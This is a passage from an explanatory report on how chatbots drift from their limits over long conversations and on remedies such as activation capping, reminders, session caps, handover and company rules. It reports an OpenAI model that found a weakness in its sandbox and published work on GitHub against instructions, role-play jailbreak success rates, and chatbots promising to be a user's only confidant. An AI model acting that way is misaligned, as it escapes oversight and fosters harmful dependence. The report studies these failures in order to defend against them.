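A model trained mostly on short conversations has few examples to learn from of following an instruction given forty turns earlier. The obvious remedy is to train it on longer conversations. In the *DIAL* experiments, adding a few unrelated turns before half of the training requests removed much of a decline over ten turns.

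OpenAI reported a similar result in July 2026 for the long-running model it had temporarily withdrawn from internal use. OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When the company trained this model to remember them, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run of a task).

In one of the incidents, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the instructions that came with the task asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the task's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to block outside access) and then submitted its work publicly. Better memory would help only if the model had lost track of the Slack instruction, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that happened or the model had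 given the GitHub instruction more weight.

OpenAI published no figures for the memory training, and it introduced other safeguards at about the same time. The tasks were technical, and put a different kind of pressure on a model than a frightened user does. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, the best evidence from OpenAI is still its October 2025 comparison of two versions of GPT-5, which Morrin describes as a 40-turn test. The newer version declined less, so an update can help, although the test doesn't show which part of the update made the difference.

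Long training conversations cost more to produce and grade than short ones. The gains may not last, since GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all three of OpenAI's multi-turn mental health measures. A model that follows instructions more closely will also follow bad ones. In Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, an instruction to stay consistent with a harmful record had its strongest effect on the leading models.

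### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to keep a model in its assistant character by changing its activations while it writes. Their method, activation capping, uses the Assistant Axis, the direction in the model's internal activity that separates its ordinary assistant replies from played roles. The update is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The symbols mean the following:

- *h* is the list of numbers that the model has computed at one layer for the current token.
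- *v* is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to length one.
- ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis, with higher values closer to the usual assistant.
- *τ* is the lowest position allowed.

Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis. Suppose *τ* is 5. If the position is 7, the difference is +2, the smaller of +2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the difference is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings the position up to exactly 5. The parts of *h* unrelated to the axis stay the same.

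Lu and colleagues used 912,000 sample replies to set *τ* at roughly the average position of the model's ordinary assistant replies. They had to apply it at several layers at once, and settled on 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues tested the cap with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character and then asked a harmful question. With the best settings, harmful replies fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, such prompts worked 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 per cent cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 per cent. They also used these attacks to choose the settings, so the cut might be smaller for other kinds of attack.

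Those prompts assign the model a role at the start, whereas boundary erosion is gradual. A few replayed conversations resemble that gradual process more closely. In one, a simulated user cut herself off from other people, and Qwen told her, "I will be with you forever". When Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages with the cap on, Qwen still offered support but encouraged her to connect with others. This is promising, but it rests on a handful of examples. The user's later messages were replies to the uncapped chatbot, so the replay can't show how she would have responded to the capped one.

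Only someone with access to a model's internals can use the method, which rules out most companies that build a product on another developer's chatbot. Neither capped model was a leading commercial model or used step-by-step reasoning. The benchmarks didn't include fiction, so the cap might spoil a story that needs a convincing villain. The cap would probably not stop a chatbot from promising, in its normal, helpful voice, that a biopsy will come back clear.

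Sometimes ordinary questions bring a model back toward its usual behavior without any such intervention. In another of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen had been playing a broker of illegal information and had answered every unethical request. After the user asked several practical questions about investing, Qwen's activations returned to their usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

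### Reminders in long conversations

A developer can also repeat the important instructions late in a conversation, so that they are among the last things the model reads before it replies. This is easy and needs no retraining. In *Drift No More?*, restating a word limit immediately brought a small model back within the limit, though a word limit is much simpler than a rule about emotional dependence.

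Anthropic has used such reminders with Claude. Its published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes a long-conversation reminder that Anthropic adds to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. Under that prompt, Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

Earlier that year, some users had complained that Claude turned cold partway through long conversations, criticising work it had been enthusiastic about or suggesting that they might be mentally unwell. Versions of the reminder that users posted online included instructions to avoid flattery and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality. We can't tell from complaints how often this happened. But a reminder triggered by length alone will mostly reach people who are in no trouble, such as someone writing a novel, and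 an instruction to look for illness may lead a model to see it where there is none.

A safer reminder would address the chatbot's own conduct, for example by instructing it not to promise outcomes or agree to be anyone's only support. A monitor could add the reminder only after the chatbot's replies showed signs of drift.

### Session limits and fresh starts

Morrin recounts that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and acknowledged that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. This blunter remedy followed the journalist Kevin Roose's long conversation with the chatbot, in which the boundary-violating material came late. Microsoft first set the cap at five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. It began raising the cap within days.

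Capping conversation length reduces the total risk of a failure only if the risk per turn rises as a conversation goes on. The two invented chatbots compared earlier each had about a 64 per cent chance of a failure within 50 turns, but one had a steady risk and the other became riskier after turn 25. Splitting those turns into two conversations of 25 would not change the steady chatbot's chance of a failure, but it would cut the other's to 39 per cent.

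Many failures also come too early for a cap to prevent. In the *Slow Drift* tests, the first breach under adaptive pressure came before turn 5 on average, which is within even Bing's five-turn limit. A limit that short would make a chatbot useless for much ordinary work and could cut off someone who has just begun to describe a crisis.

Companies have since turned to milder limits for adults and stricter ones for minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced dismissible reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. That November, Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s.

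A fresh start without a cap has the same advantage, since it removes the chatbot's earlier concessions from the context. But it also removes everything else, including warnings the chatbot still needs, such as a user's remark that she has stopped eating. Some users in the chat logs got around fresh starts by pasting in text that restored "their" chatbot.

The software could instead start a new context with a short summary of what the user has said. The summary would have to be written carefully, because recording "the assistant is her only confidant" would carry the worst concession forward. It should record the promise as a mistake to correct, since the user will still remember it.

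### Ending a conversation and handing over

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer app, as a last resort against persistent abuse. Anthropic did this mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, and instructed Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start another chat immediately. The feature may stop a long series of abusive requests, but it is the wrong response to a lonely user who has grown dependent.

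Morrin, like Ni and Yang, worries about abrupt refusals. Research on therapy associates imposed endings with poorer outcomes, although patients who were already doing badly may be more likely to have their therapy cut short. People who contact crisis lines often improve during the conversation, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that. Morrin adds that none of this proves that any particular chatbot rule does harm.

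Handing over to a person avoids leaving the user alone, but only if someone is available, and the number of users makes that difficult. If each of the million or so ChatGPT users a week who express suicidal planning or intent had one 20-minute conversation with a counsellor, that would take about 350,000 hours a week, or full-time work for nearly 9,000 people who did nothing else. A company could reserve the handover for the most urgent cases, but it would then depend on a detector to choose them.

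The person taking over can also be someone the user knows. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive an alert if human reviewers see signs of acute distress. This reduces the demand on crisis services, but the teenager loses some privacy, and a few teenagers are in danger from their parents. For a user who isn't in immediate danger, the chatbot can help write a message to a sister or a doctor and keep talking until somebody answers.

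### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Both companies publish their principles for how a model should behave, and these give different answers to a user who keeps pushing.

OpenAI relies on a ranking of instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) puts a few absolute limits at the top, called red lines, which cover harms such as terrorism, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking fundamentally the same. Users can't override root-level rules, but they can explicitly override user-level principles. Context alone can override the weakest defaults, which OpenAI calls guidelines.

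Under this system, a user has no more authority on the tenth request than on the first, which should protect root-level rules from persistent users. Guidelines are more vulnerable, because a long and intimate conversation is the kind of context that could override them without anyone asking, so it matters where OpenAI places each rule. In October 2025, it added a root-level section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

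The 2026 version adds rules about context that also bear on drift. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A chatbot that followed the first rule would not assume that a user who asked it to talk late on one bad night wanted to do so every night.

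OpenAI doesn't want a model to overrule people for their own good. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the decision to the user. In March, OpenAI argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of the good, it would be judging morality for everyone.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any sensible rule for itself. It also sets some hard constraints, things Claude should never do, and explains the reasons for them in the hope that Claude will agree. Anthropic is more direct than OpenAI about pressure, and lists persistent pressure among the tactics Claude should resist when someone tries to destabilise its values. If a user makes a persuasive case for breaking a hard constraint,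 Claude can admit that the argument is interesting and still decline.

Those constraints mostly concern catastrophes, such as mass-casualty weapons, and sexual material involving children. None of them forbids agreeing to be someone's only confidant. Anthropic leaves that to Claude's judgement, but advises that Claude can support a person who relies on it while showing that it cares about their having other support. Gabbard's objection to relying on therapists' judgement applies here too. A root-level rule is safer in that respect, if the model follows it.

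OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves forty turns into a conversation.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals.

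New York's law took effect earlier, in November 2025. It also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The law does not require operators to suggest a break.

The crisis protocols address the most serious danger, though a chatbot can give the hotline number and still encourage the user to depend on the chatbot. The three-hour reminders will do little against drift. At one message a minute, the first would arrive after 180 turns, and in most of the simulated tests the chatbots failed within ten or twenty. The reminders may still help with lost sleep and compulsive use.

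### Withdrawing a promise

Suppose the chatbot in the biopsy case has already promised a good result and agreed to be the user's only confidant. It could just behave better from then on, but she would still believe the promises, and they would still be in the chatbot's context. Or it could suddenly refuse to discuss her fears, but she might then feel abandoned just before she gets the result.

The chatbot would do better to correct itself openly. For example, it could write, "Earlier I told you that you would be all right. I shouldn't have, because I can't know that. I can keep talking with you while you wait, and I'd like to help you tell your sister how frightened you are."

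This makes the chatbot responsible for the mistake and doesn't blame the user for asking. It also says what the chatbot can still offer, so the user is less likely to take the correction as a rejection. The wording needs care, because a frightened person may hear "I can't know that" as a hint of bad news. The chatbot could add that it has learned nothing new about her result and that many biopsies find nothing dangerous.

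The apology must not contain another false promise. A chatbot can't promise to be available whenever she needs it, and it may not know what it will remember. Cornelißen points out that, under the new *Model Spec*, a model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has.

Research on therapy offers some support for this approach. Morrin cites meta-analyses which found that patients tend to do better when they and their therapists resolve a rupture, a breakdown in their working relationship. This is a correlation, and patients who are already improving may find it easier to make up with a therapist. The findings also concern human therapists, who can remember the rupture the following week, while a chatbot may not.

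Nobody seems to have tested such a correction on chatbots. In the closest experiment, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* replaced a concerning reply with a safer one and found slightly less concerning behaviour afterwards. This shows the benefit of avoiding the mistake rather than of correcting it. A correction leaves the original promise in the conversation, where the model may still copy it, but also adds an example of the chatbot keeping a limit.

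A researcher could compare these by stopping the same conversation just after the promise and continuing it with an open correction, a flat refusal, or a neutral reply that ignores the promise. Each version would end with the same request to be the user's only confidant. How often the chatbot agreed would show whether the correction restored the limit. To find out whether the correction also avoided hurting the user, the researcher would need consenting volunteers and a milder promise than one about cancer, and would ask them afterwards whether they felt dismissed and whether they had talked to anyone else.
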